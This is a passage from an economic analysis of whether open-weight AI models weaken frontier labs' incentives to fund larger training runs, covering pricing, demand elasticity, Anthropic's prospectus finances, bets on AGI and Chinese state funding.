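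This is the opposite of his result for labs that publish everything immediately. But Gan assumes that each additional lab comes with its own computing and doesn't reduce what the winner earns. A real entrant has to raise money for its computing, and if it releases its weights, it probably reduces what the winner earns. His result also depends on how he counts the danger. If every additional lab adds to the total risk of catastrophe, labs may put a smaller share of their computing into research once there are more than three labs.

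### Formal models of openness

Other formal papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly address related questions. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), customers can leave their provider for an open-weight model. This option lowers the fee the provider can charge but doesn't change how much it invests, much as in the simplest version of Taylor's analysis. The investment is in safety, though, so the paper offers only indirect evidence about training runs.

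A lab can also respond to a competitor without training a new model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer whose customer builds an application on its model and can switch to a competitor's in the next period. The customer gets better at adapting the model as it uses it, and loses that experience if it switches. If the experience is worth little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If it is worth more, the developer publishes less, to make switching harder. If it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model more and stays.

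Xu and colleagues assume that the quality of AI models is fixed, so the developer in their analysis can't train a better one. Still, their result weakens the claim that a lab must train sooner or lose its customers. If customers have built products around a lab's model, the lab can keep some of those customers by lowering its price, which may cost less than a larger training run.

Openness may also encourage investment by the companies that publish their models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to estimate what openness is worth to them. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the cost. Jamison and Yu attribute the rest to what a developer learns from people who build on its model, which helps it improve the next one. But they infer this long-term value by assuming that developers choose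 the most profitable degree of openness. If a company published its weights for prestige or to please a government, they would count that motive as expected future profit.

### Whether the next run grows or shrinks

When a lab's lead over open models narrows, its next training run should be larger or start sooner than planned if competition speeds up spending, and be smaller or start later than planned if the slowdown argument is right.

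Rising budgets alone would not show that open models speed up spending, because a lab may spend more as its revenue grows or to keep up with closed competitors. A better test would compare a training run with the lab's plans from before its lead narrowed, and with the plans of labs that kept their lead. It would also have to cover more than one run, since a lab can use money it has already raised to build its next model sooner and then struggle to pay for the one after that.

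## The argument that leading labs stay profitable when models become commodities

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued days after Kimi K3's launch that OpenAI and Anthropic could do well even if customers came to see AI models as interchangeable. A company with lower costs than its competitors can still profit at a price too low for them to make money. If he is right, the slowdown argument may fail at its second step, because open models could lower prices without destroying the return on frontier models.

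### Profit in a commodity market

One barrel of oil is as good as another, so every producer gets the same price. How low that price can go depends on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Thompson imagines three suppliers that can each produce 10 units, and buyers who want 25 units at a price of $20.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
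| A | $10 | 10 | $10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| C | $20 | 5 | $0 | $0 |

The buyers need 5 units from C, and C won't produce them for less than $20. A and B can therefore charge $20 too, or slightly less to make sure they sell everything. C covers its marginal cost but has nothing left for research or debt, so it eventually goes bankrupt. The price then rises until a new supplier enters or the others expand.

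A company that hosts an open model could be in C's position. If the host spends $20 to produce an answer and sells it at cost, a frontier lab that spends $10 can charge the same price and keep $10. Unlike the host, the lab has to pay for research and training out of that $10.

### The cost of a correct answer

Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably have among the lowest costs for frontier-quality answers. One reason is token efficiency, meaning how few tokens a model uses to reach a correct answer. It matters more now that many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, the two models got the same score when Sol ran at its second-highest effort level. Sol used 20,000 tokens per task and cost $1.18, while K3 used 48,000 and cost $2.00, even though its tokens were a quarter cheaper.

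A lab with many customers can also serve each request at a lower cost. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one read can produce tokens for many requests at once.

The labs also sell each level of capability for months before competitors reach it, and they spend that time making it cheaper to run. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to find wasted work in the computation that produces each token, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026). A day after describing this work, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80% and the price of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* presents the cuts as savings passed on to customers. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, so costs may have fallen by less than prices.

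All these figures are prices, and a closed model's price can be far above its cost. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar results, but it cost buyers more because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. An open model's price is a better guide to its cost because hosts compete to serve it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated that hosts of Meta's Llama 3 charged less than twice what it cost to rent the chips.

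The labs' cost advantage is less certain for easier work. In a chart that Willison describes, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 3 cents per task, while the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that Luna had a similar score in July and cost 21 cents per task. An 80% cut would bring that to about 4 cents. With prices that close, it is hard to tell which company has the lower costs.

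In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach uses an example from steel to warn labs against leaving the cheap work to others. In the 1960s, small mills with much lower capital costs began making rebar, the least profitable product. Companies like U.S. Steel gave up rebar to concentrate on better products, and the small mills then took those markets too. OpenAI's price cut for Luna suggests that the company doesn't intend to give up the cheap work.

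Thompson's reasoning also allows for a supplier with lower costs than any lab. In Stratechery's *Amazon’s Durability* (May 2026), he argued that Amazon's cloud business was positioned to have a lasting cost advantage in inference because it designs its own chips. A lab that rents computing power also pays for the cloud provider's profit. If Amazon ran an open model on its own chips, it would avoid both that markup and the cost of training, and it could be supplier A.

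### When computing power stops being scarce

Thompson doesn't think the market for frontier models works like his example yet. The labs don't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants their models, so they can charge far more than their costs. He calls this a price umbrella because the shortage also keeps other suppliers' prices high. He doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run, and thinks they look cheap because the shortage lets OpenAI and Anthropic charge more.

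Customers also specifically want these two labs' models. Thompson points out that SpaceX and Meta have rented capacity to Anthropic because demand for their own models was weaker. Current prices therefore reflect both better models and scarce chips, and open models could weaken the effect of each. Thompson's April Stratechery article, *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, had urged Meta to publish its Muse model, arguing that a widely available frontier model would reduce other labs' pricing power and make them compete harder for chips. That argument is much closer to Lambert's view than Thompson's July essay is.

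The shortage may last a while. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who expected demand to exceed capacity through 2027. Thompson's example of three suppliers shows what could happen afterwards. Suppose A and B each expand to 15 units, and buyers want 28 units at $15. Buyers no longer need C, so the price falls to $15. A sells 50% more than before, but its profit falls from $100 to $75, and B makes no profit.

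A surplus of computing capacity could come suddenly. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta would rent out spare capacity if it had built too much. Evans (2026) points out that other companies would be doing the same at the same time if AI turned out to need less computing than expected. Cheaper chips would help a lab that rents them by the month, but a lab with a five-year lease, like the one Anthropic has for Google's chips, would keep paying the old price. A new host would pay the lower price, which could make the lab the high-cost supplier.

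Hosts may also catch up in scale. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. That comparison excludes ChatGPT, and many of Fireworks' tokens may come from smaller models, but a host of this size can also keep its chips busy. If hosts cut their cost per answer from $20 to $12, a lab whose cost is $10 would keep $2 instead of $10. The lab would have to rely on token efficiency and a better model, since scale would no longer give it an advantage.

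PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are already below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are covering the difference. Lower costs don't guarantee a profit against a competitor that sells at a loss, though the competitor can do so only as long as someone funds it.

### Making up for lower prices with volume

Thompson expects spending on inference to grow much faster than training costs. Much of that growth would come from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot. Labs could then charge less per answer and make up the difference in volume.

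Suppose a lab halves its price from $10 to $5, while its cost of serving each unit falls from $5 to $3.

| | Before | Volume doubles | Volume triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Cost per unit | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| Units sold | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Revenue | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Gross profit | $5 | $4 | $6 |

The lab now earns $2 per unit instead of $5, so volume has to grow 2.5 times for gross profit to recover.

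Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly volume responds to price. If the elasticity is e, dividing the price by r multiplies volume by r to the power e. When the price halves, an elasticity of 1 doubles volume and leaves revenue unchanged, while an elasticity of about 1.6 triples volume. The lab in the example needs an elasticity of about 1.3 to keep the same gross profit.

The elasticity a lab needs to maintain its profit depends on why prices fall. If cost and price both halve, an elasticity of 1 is enough. But if competition pushes the price from $10 to $7 while the cost stays at $5, the lab needs an elasticity of about 2.6. Higher volume therefore makes up for price cuts much more easily when they come from cheaper computing than when an open competitor forces them.

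Measured elasticities are too low to support Thompson's argument, at least in the short run. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. They compared hosts of the same open model, to keep differences in model quality from distorting the result, and found an elasticity of 1.11. At that elasticity, the lab's volume would grow 2.2 times and its gross profit would fall to $4.30.

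Even an elasticity of 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole, because it includes customers who moved from one host to another and requests that OpenRouter's software automatically sent to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues think the market's elasticity is substantially smaller. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise describes overall demand as inelastic, though it found that people used some very cheap models for far more tasks.

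The response to a large price cut in the summer of 2026 is only weak evidence against this. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level at a discount of about 60%, and use of Luna to 13.8 times at about 90%, which implies elasticities of roughly 1.9 and 1.1. However, about three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Both models were also probably growing anyway, since they had launched only weeks earlier and their use rose by another 38% after the discount ended. A lab can gain a lot by cutting its own price, but labs can't all take customers from each other if they all cut prices.

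The long-run response could be larger, since businesses need time to find uses for cheap AI. According to Fortune (2026), token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. William Stanley Jevons observed this with coal and steam engines in 1865. Apollo has a stake in growing demand because its funds led the lending for Anthropic's chips. Models also improved greatly over the same period, so people would have bought more even if prices hadn't changed.

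### Products and customer data

Labs can also earn money from the products they build around their models. Thompson points to two programming tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People tend to stay with the tool they started with, and he expects this to be even more common among customers who aren't programmers. Running a popular product also gives a lab data it can use to improve its next model. There is some evidence that customers are loyal. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models.

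continuouswritting, in *Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball, compares model weights with programming languages. Google makes its Dart language available to everyone and benefits from what developers build with it. The comparison suits Google better than OpenAI, because a programming language costs far less than a frontier model and Google can pay for it with advertising revenue. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) suggests a more drastic step. Labs could stop selling access to their best models and use them to run software businesses of their own, which would also prevent distillation.

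The economist Brad DeLong, in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, agrees that lasting value lies in trusted data, reliability and the way AI fits into a customer's work. But he expects most of that value to go to customers and to companies that manage data, because tools like Claude Code are becoming commodities too. He calls this the airline scenario, after an industry that is very useful but earns very little. DeLong admits that his similar past predictions about Google and Facebook were wrong.

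A lab that stays profitable through its products may still cut its training budget. A customer who stays for the product might not notice if the lab waited another six months to train a better model. The lab could even run somebody else's open model inside its product. Software companies can do this too, and Thompson thinks access to competitive models could help them resist the labs. A lab can justify a large training run only if customers will pay more for the improved model or would leave without it.

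*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) argues that enough customers care about having a better model for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge a premium. In its account, each model loses its advantage within months, but the two labs keep their premium by releasing new models at a median interval of eight weeks, about half the time open models need to catch up. If that is right, a lab that trained less often would risk losing the premium.

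### When gross profit does not cover training

A company will keep selling a product as long as the price is above its marginal cost, even if the company never recovers what it spent on development. Thompson's April essay gives the example of a $1,000 factory that makes widgets for $10 each. At any price above $10, the owner is better off running the factory than closing it, but may decide not to build another. A lab in the same position would keep selling its current model and cancel the next training run.

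Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, argues that labs can't treat training as an occasional investment. DeLong quotes him contrasting train tracks, which last for decades, with leading models, which lose their edge in months. DeLong replies that Marcus gives no figures, and that even a short-lived model can earn back its cost if use grows fast enough. He adds that if models do improve that quickly, labs may be able to charge more for them or find new customers.

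Even if inference outgrows training costs, as Thompson predicts, a lab may not be able to pay for its next model, because the money for training comes out of gross profit rather than revenue. In the example where volume triples, revenue grows by 50% but gross profit grows by only 20%, from $5 to $6. If the lab had been spending $4 on training, it could raise that to $5 and still have $1 left. If the next model cost $8, the lab would be $2 short, even with lower unit costs and the added volume.

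By late October, Thompson was less confident than he had been in July. Writing about the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, he called its core business very profitable but warned that "competition may eat all of the profits". He also expected the company to keep issuing shares, shrinking existing investors' stakes. A lab in that position can keep building larger models only if investors will fund them before the profits arrive.

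## The argument that investors are betting on AGI, not on current margins

Investors may keep funding labs with thin margins if they are betting on a far larger payoff, usually from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The first company to build it could sell almost any kind of office work, research or design, and might earn far more than labs now earn from selling tokens. An investor making that bet cares mainly about whether the lab builds AGI first, and cheap competition from Kimi K3 barely changes the odds. The slowdown argument would then fail at its third step, because lower returns on current models would not reduce investment in future ones.

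### What Anthropic has told investors

The best evidence of what a lab promises its funders is the prospectus, or S-1, that Anthropic filed in October 2026. A company must publish one before selling shares to the American public, and shareholders can sue over false statements in it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

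On November 2, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In another amendment eight days later, it said it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had already estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

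In Anthropic's video for prospective shareholders, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of creating "an age of miracles". Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that he also said the company had to operate a viable business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

There is less evidence that investors are betting on AGI. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, did not include it when he listed what would justify Anthropic's price in an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. He listed lasting revenue, loyal customers, spare cash, and a gross margin of 70%, up from the 44% he estimated before the filing.

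Rolfes's figures suggest that an investor could justify Anthropic's share price without betting on AGI. The shares went on sale at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or 7.5 times the roughly $200 billion in revenue that Rolfes cites as the projection for 2028. At a 70% gross margin, that revenue would leave $140 billion a year to pay for research and everything else. At 44%, it would leave $88 billion. An investor who buys on this reasoning is betting on wide margins, which open models threaten.

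### What the labs hold and what they owe

By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion when it filed and still held about $131 billion. If so, it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding in 2021. According to Sacra, its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), set out the day before pricing, the company was selling about 97% of the shares itself, so nearly all of the money went to Anthropic rather than to earlier investors. It gave up only about 5% of the company in return. Lambert expects open models to make such fundraising harder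 by lowering labs' market valuations, but four months after Kimi K3's release Anthropic could still raise a great deal of money for a small stake.

OpenAI had more trouble raising money that autumn. It had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and after postponing its own listing it planned to raise at least $30 billion more at $1.4 trillion. It scaled back the plan after AI stocks fell sharply. By early November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected $20 billion at most, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). The total had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

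The new price was still 47% above the one in March, so investors had hardly lost faith in OpenAI. But they evidently cared how AI stocks did in a given month, and somebody betting purely on AGI some years away would have little reason to, unless the fall reflected new doubts about AGI itself.

Anthropic has promised to spend much more money than it holds. The table combines figures from Sacra, CBS News and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

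| Anthropic's money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, end of September 2026 | 131.9 |
| Credit it could still draw on | 14.8 |
| Raised in the November listing | 81.3 |
| Commitments due within 12 months of September | 69.8 |
| All commitments through 2030 | 447.5 |
| Commitments after 2030, nearly all by 2045 | 447.9 |
| Total commitments | 895.4 |

Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing. About $213.8 billion of it is in arrangements that Anthropic could end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150–175 billion. Some contracts have take-or-pay terms, which require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

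Anthropic warns in the prospectus that all this spending may not lead to more revenue or growth. Cheaper competition could be one reason. The company says price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, thinks this may reflect price cuts by competitors. Sacra points to open-weight models in particular. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Fireworks runs Kimi K3 on US servers without keeping customers' data, which may reassure companies that would not send their data to China.

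### How much research customers pay for

A lab that can fund its research from customer revenue doesn't need investors who believe in AGI, but Anthropic needed outside money in 2025. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* collects leaked figures that put Anthropic's training spending that year at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40%. On revenue of about $4.6 billion, that margin would have left $1.8 billion, enough to cover about 45% of the training spending, with nothing left for other expenses. That share is only a rough guide because leaks are weak evidence.

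A year later, customers were covering about 96% of Anthropic's operating costs, including research. Sacra reports that the company had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing. Other operating costs were about $15.7 billion, which left an operating loss of $1.3 billion. The computing figure combines research with serving customers, so gross profit can't be calculated from these numbers. Some of the operating costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash, which is partly why the company could take in more cash than it spent.

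The idea that investors fund a lab's losses until AGI arrives fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, at least in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue covered less than two-fifths of its costs. Anthropic's success with customers has made its current margins more important. Its revenue nearly covered its costs in those nine months. If it had charged 20% less for the same amount of use, it would have lost another $6.6 billion, which investors would have had to cover.

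The commitments depend on customers too. The $447.5 billion due through 2030 averages about $105 billion a year. If computing continued to take 57% of revenue, as it did in those nine months, Anthropic would need about $186 billion of revenue a year to support that spending, which is close to the projection for 2028. A company that expected its present business to keep growing fast would make roughly the same commitments, so they don't show by themselves that anybody is betting on AGI.

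### An illustrative bet

A bet on AGI can justify a training run that ordinary sales would never pay for, but the bet's value depends on how long the winner stays ahead. Suppose a run costs $30 billion and has a 5% chance of producing AGI before anyone else. If it succeeds, the lab earns $100 billion a month until an open model catches up. That is almost 18 times Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the run fails, the lab earns nothing from it.

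The expected profit is the chance of success times the monthly profit times the length of the lead, minus the cost of the run. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Lead over open models | Profit if the run succeeds | Value of a 5% chance | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 400 | 20 | −10 |
| 6 months | 600 | 30 | 0 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 60 | +30 |

The run has a 5% chance of success. That makes it a good bet with a 12-month lead, because the lab needs only a 2.5% chance to break even. With a four-month lead, which is about how far open models trail today, the lab needs a 7.5% chance, so the same run is a bad bet. Open followers can therefore weaken the AGI bet as they weaken an ordinary product, by shortening the lead.

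Current margins can also decide whether such a bet goes ahead. A run that fails to produce AGI will probably still produce a model that customers want. If ordinary sales of that model brought in $15 billion after inference costs, the run with a four-month lead would be worth $35 billion and the lab would pay for it. If open models cut those sales to $5 billion, the run would be worth $25 billion and the lab would cancel it. Thin margins are irrelevant only if the chance of AGI is worth at least the full cost of the run.

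In the same example, even with a year's lead, the 5% chance of success is worth $60 billion, or 4% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. To account for half of the valuation at the same monthly profit, the bet on AGI would need a lead of more than 12 years, or a 50% chance of success and a 15-month lead. Some investors may well value Anthropic mostly as a bet on AGI, but they have to expect a lead several times as long as the one closed models have now.

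Competition from another closed lab makes the open model matter less, because the open model can only take away profits that this competition has left. Suppose a closed rival reaches AGI two months after the first lab. If the two labs then cut prices until neither makes a profit, the bet is worth $10 billion whenever the open model arrives. If they split the $100 billion a month instead, the bet is worth $15 billion when the open model comes after four months and $35 billion when it comes after 12.

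### Whether the lead would grow

The bet looks better if the leader's AI can take over the company's research. The example assumes that profits end once an open model matches the first AGI, but by then the leader may have something much better to sell.

Suppose the leader's research becomes five times as fast when its AI takes over the work, and a follower gets an equally good AI four months later and speeds up by as much. The follower is still four months behind, but four months now bring as much progress as 20 did before, so the difference between the two models is much larger. In Taylor's model, customers pay for the difference between the best model and the free one, so the leader could earn a lot without a longer lead than it has today.

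The lead itself gets longer only if the follower speeds up less than the leader. That could happen because the follower has fewer chips, or because the leader keeps its best model private so the follower can't distill it. If the follower's research only doubles in speed, it needs 14 months to reach the level that the leader reached after four. The lead would then have grown to ten months, making the 5% bet worth $50 billion, more than the $30 billion cost of the run.

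This is probably the best reply to the claim that open followers undermine the bet, and it fits what Anthropic has told investors about closing the loop. It also explains why a lab might want enormous amounts of computing for its own use. Anthropic says its commitments will support research and its own use of Claude as well as customer demand. According to Willison, co-founder Tom Brown said in the video for investors that the company trains and serves Claude on the same four families of chips. Much of the computing it buys for customers could therefore presumably go to research instead.

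One difficulty is that a lab keeping its best model private gives up the revenue from selling it, so it needs more money from investors just when it has less to show them. Another is that a published model that can do AI research would help every follower with enough chips, including those that could not have built such a model.

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones show no clear growth in the gap so far. These estimates are a poor guide to what would happen after AI takes over most research, but an investor who expects the closed models' lead to compound is relying on a change that the estimates don't yet show.

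### Power, safety and the fear of falling behind

The people who run a lab may want something other than money from AGI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share with no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors.

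The founders could therefore approve a run that loses money on average. If they thought that being first would make AI safer, and would pay $15 billion for that, the bet with a four-month lead would be worth $35 billion to them, more than its $30 billion cost. They could spend money Anthropic already has on this basis, but they couldn't raise more from people who value safety less, because the bet would be worth only $20 billion to a new shareholder.

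A short lead also weakens the safety motive. A lab that reaches AGI first and handles it carefully has four months before anyone can run an equally capable open model and remove its safeguards. Someone who wants AGI for power has the same problem, unless four months is enough to gain an advantage that later arrivals can't undo.

A company can also spend more than its chance of winning would justify because it fears what it would lose by staying out. Suppose a lab's existing business is worth $400 billion, and there is a 5% chance that a rival will build AGI and make that business worthless unless the lab keeps up. Avoiding that risk is worth $20 billion. Adding the $20 billion that the four-month bet is worth brings the total to $40 billion, which justifies the $30 billion run.

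Anthropic's reported claim that it will lose to rivals unless it closes the loop fits this motive. So does its position, according to Mowshowitz, that it will slow its development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort. However, a single reading of one company's prospectus is not much evidence about the rest of the industry, and companies selling shares have reason to make the race sound urgent.

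Open models reduce the fear of falling behind in the race to AGI as well as the reward for winning it. If anyone can download AGI four months after a rival builds it, a cloud company or a bank that stayed out of the race would be behind for only four months. A lab that makes its money selling models would still have reason to worry, because a free AGI would ruin its business no matter who was first. But staying in the race would protect that business for only a few months, so the lab would have less reason to spend $30 billion on doing so.

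### Funders who can't wait for AGI

Lenders earn only interest, so they don't benefit from a small chance of an enormous profit. A lender who lent $30 billion for the run in the example, and was repaid only if it succeeded, would need to collect $600 billion from a success to break even. With a four-month lead, the lab would have earned only $400 billion. Lenders therefore want to know that the lab can make its payments in the 19 cases out of 20 where AGI doesn't arrive, which requires ordinary revenue or a guarantor such as Broadcom.

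Shareholders can gain from a bet that is unlikely to succeed, but many buyers of listed shares also want results along the way. Rolfes wants to see cash flow that isn't all spent on the next generation of computing. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* expects stock market pressure to change how Anthropic behaves, and predicts that in the near term the company will put cost efficiency ahead of new capabilities in Claude Code. The founders' votes protect them from a shareholder revolt, but raising money still costs more when the share price falls.

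Cloud companies have a third reason to fund AI labs. Rolfes describes them as financing their own customers, who then spend the money on their cloud services. The cloud companies also help sell the labs' models. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays each of them. A cloud company may support a lab with thin margins to keep its data centers busy. But if customers moved to open models, it could rent the same chips to companies that host those models, so its support for the lab may be less dependable than it looks.

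Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its listing come to roughly $210 billion. That would cover its computing commitments, at their average annual rate, for about two years without any revenue from customers, so it could keep training through a long price war. But about $235 billion of its commitments through 2030 would remain uncovered. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time the cash runs out, Anthropic will have to get that money from customers or from investors, who will by then have several more years of margins to judge it by.

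## The argument that governments would fund frontier AI anyway

If investors gave up on OpenAI or Anthropic, a government might pay for the next model instead. A state can want AI for its army or its economy, and it can fund a model from taxes without selling access to it. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the American and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national security priority, and Beijing wants its own technology partly to strengthen its military. If states replaced all the money that private investors withdrew, the slowdown argument would fail at its third step, even if open models ruined the labs' profits.

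### Why a lagging state might join the race

One reply to Taylor's 2024 post argues that open models weaken a company's motive to race but can strengthen a country's. The commenter imagines a Chinese government that thinks it is too far behind to catch up, so it spends its money on other defenses against a powerful foreign AI. Then somebody publishes a strong open model, Chinese researchers learn from it and get close to the frontier, and the government decides that the race is worth joining.

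Taylor pointed out that a company trailing its rivals could reason the same way. The commenter answered that the company would then have to sell its model against a free one, which matters much less to a government. In an invented example, catching up is at first worth $200 billion to either a company or a government.

| | Cost | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
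| State or company, no open model | 100 | 20% | 200 | −60 |
| State, with an open model to learn from | 50 | 60% | 200 | +70 |
| Company, with an open model to learn from | 50 | 60% | 50 | −20 |

The open model makes catching up cheaper and more likely for both, but it also takes away most of what the company could earn.

The example assumes that the state gets nothing from the open model except lessons in how to build its own. If the state could get $150 billion of the $200 billion by downloading the model, training its own would add only $50 billion, and it would decide against doing so for the same reason as the company. An open model should therefore encourage governments to train their own if they want to lead or fear losing access to other countries' models, and give the rest a cheap alternative.

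Taylor also asked whether a government would value a lead differently from a company. The commenter suggested that it might expect the first country to get far enough ahead to win an economic or military contest outright. A lead would be worth little to such a government unless it was large. But a country can't get a year ahead if its rivals can download a model only four months behind. It would have to keep its best model secret, and the state would have to pay for that model because it would have no customers.

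### State money in China

China is the best example of public money replacing private money. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, as private and Western investors retreated. Those figures cover every industry, though, and AI developers have had little trouble finding private money.

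China's main state fund for AI is fairly small. The government set it up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.8 billion), and it can invest only in AI. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) traced only about 5.4 billion yuan of its investments 21 months later. These included a 0.28% stake in DeepSeek, bought for about 980 million yuan ($144 million). The fund also led Moonshot's $3.5 billion round in July.

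Moonshot set out to raise $1–2 billion and got far more because investors were excited about Kimi K3, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). A private investor led its previous round in May, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile took part, as 华尔街见闻's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值* reports. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in October from a similar mix of technology investors and state institutions (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*). These rounds show that the Chinese state is willing to own part of an open-weight lab, but not that it would fund one alone.

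Much larger sums are going into data centers. The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026) reports that in June 2026 government agencies were drafting a plan for a nationwide network of computing hubs, which would cost 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion). Digi.no's *Kina investerer tungt i KI* (2026) adds that the money would be spread over five years, that China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centers, and that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology. In July, the state planning agency said it expected investment in computing networks to total 4 trillion yuan for 2026–2030. Its spokesperson said most of this would come from enterprises (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)), but some of the largest enterprises involved are state-owned.

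Labs may also get help that doesn't appear in these totals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, says that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. The committees were arguing for an American response, so they had reason to emphasize the subsidies.

Even so, the Chinese government seems to care about returns. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) puts Chinese AI investment in 2026 at 13 times the revenue from models, and reports that an official Communist Party publication has warned against building data centers without enough demand.

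Chip supply may limit Chinese labs more than money does. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a lab that can't buy enough chips can't turn a subsidy into a larger training run. Some labs get around the rules. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) claims that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, which would be more than the national AI fund. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, because a company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad.

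### Why Beijing allows powerful open releases

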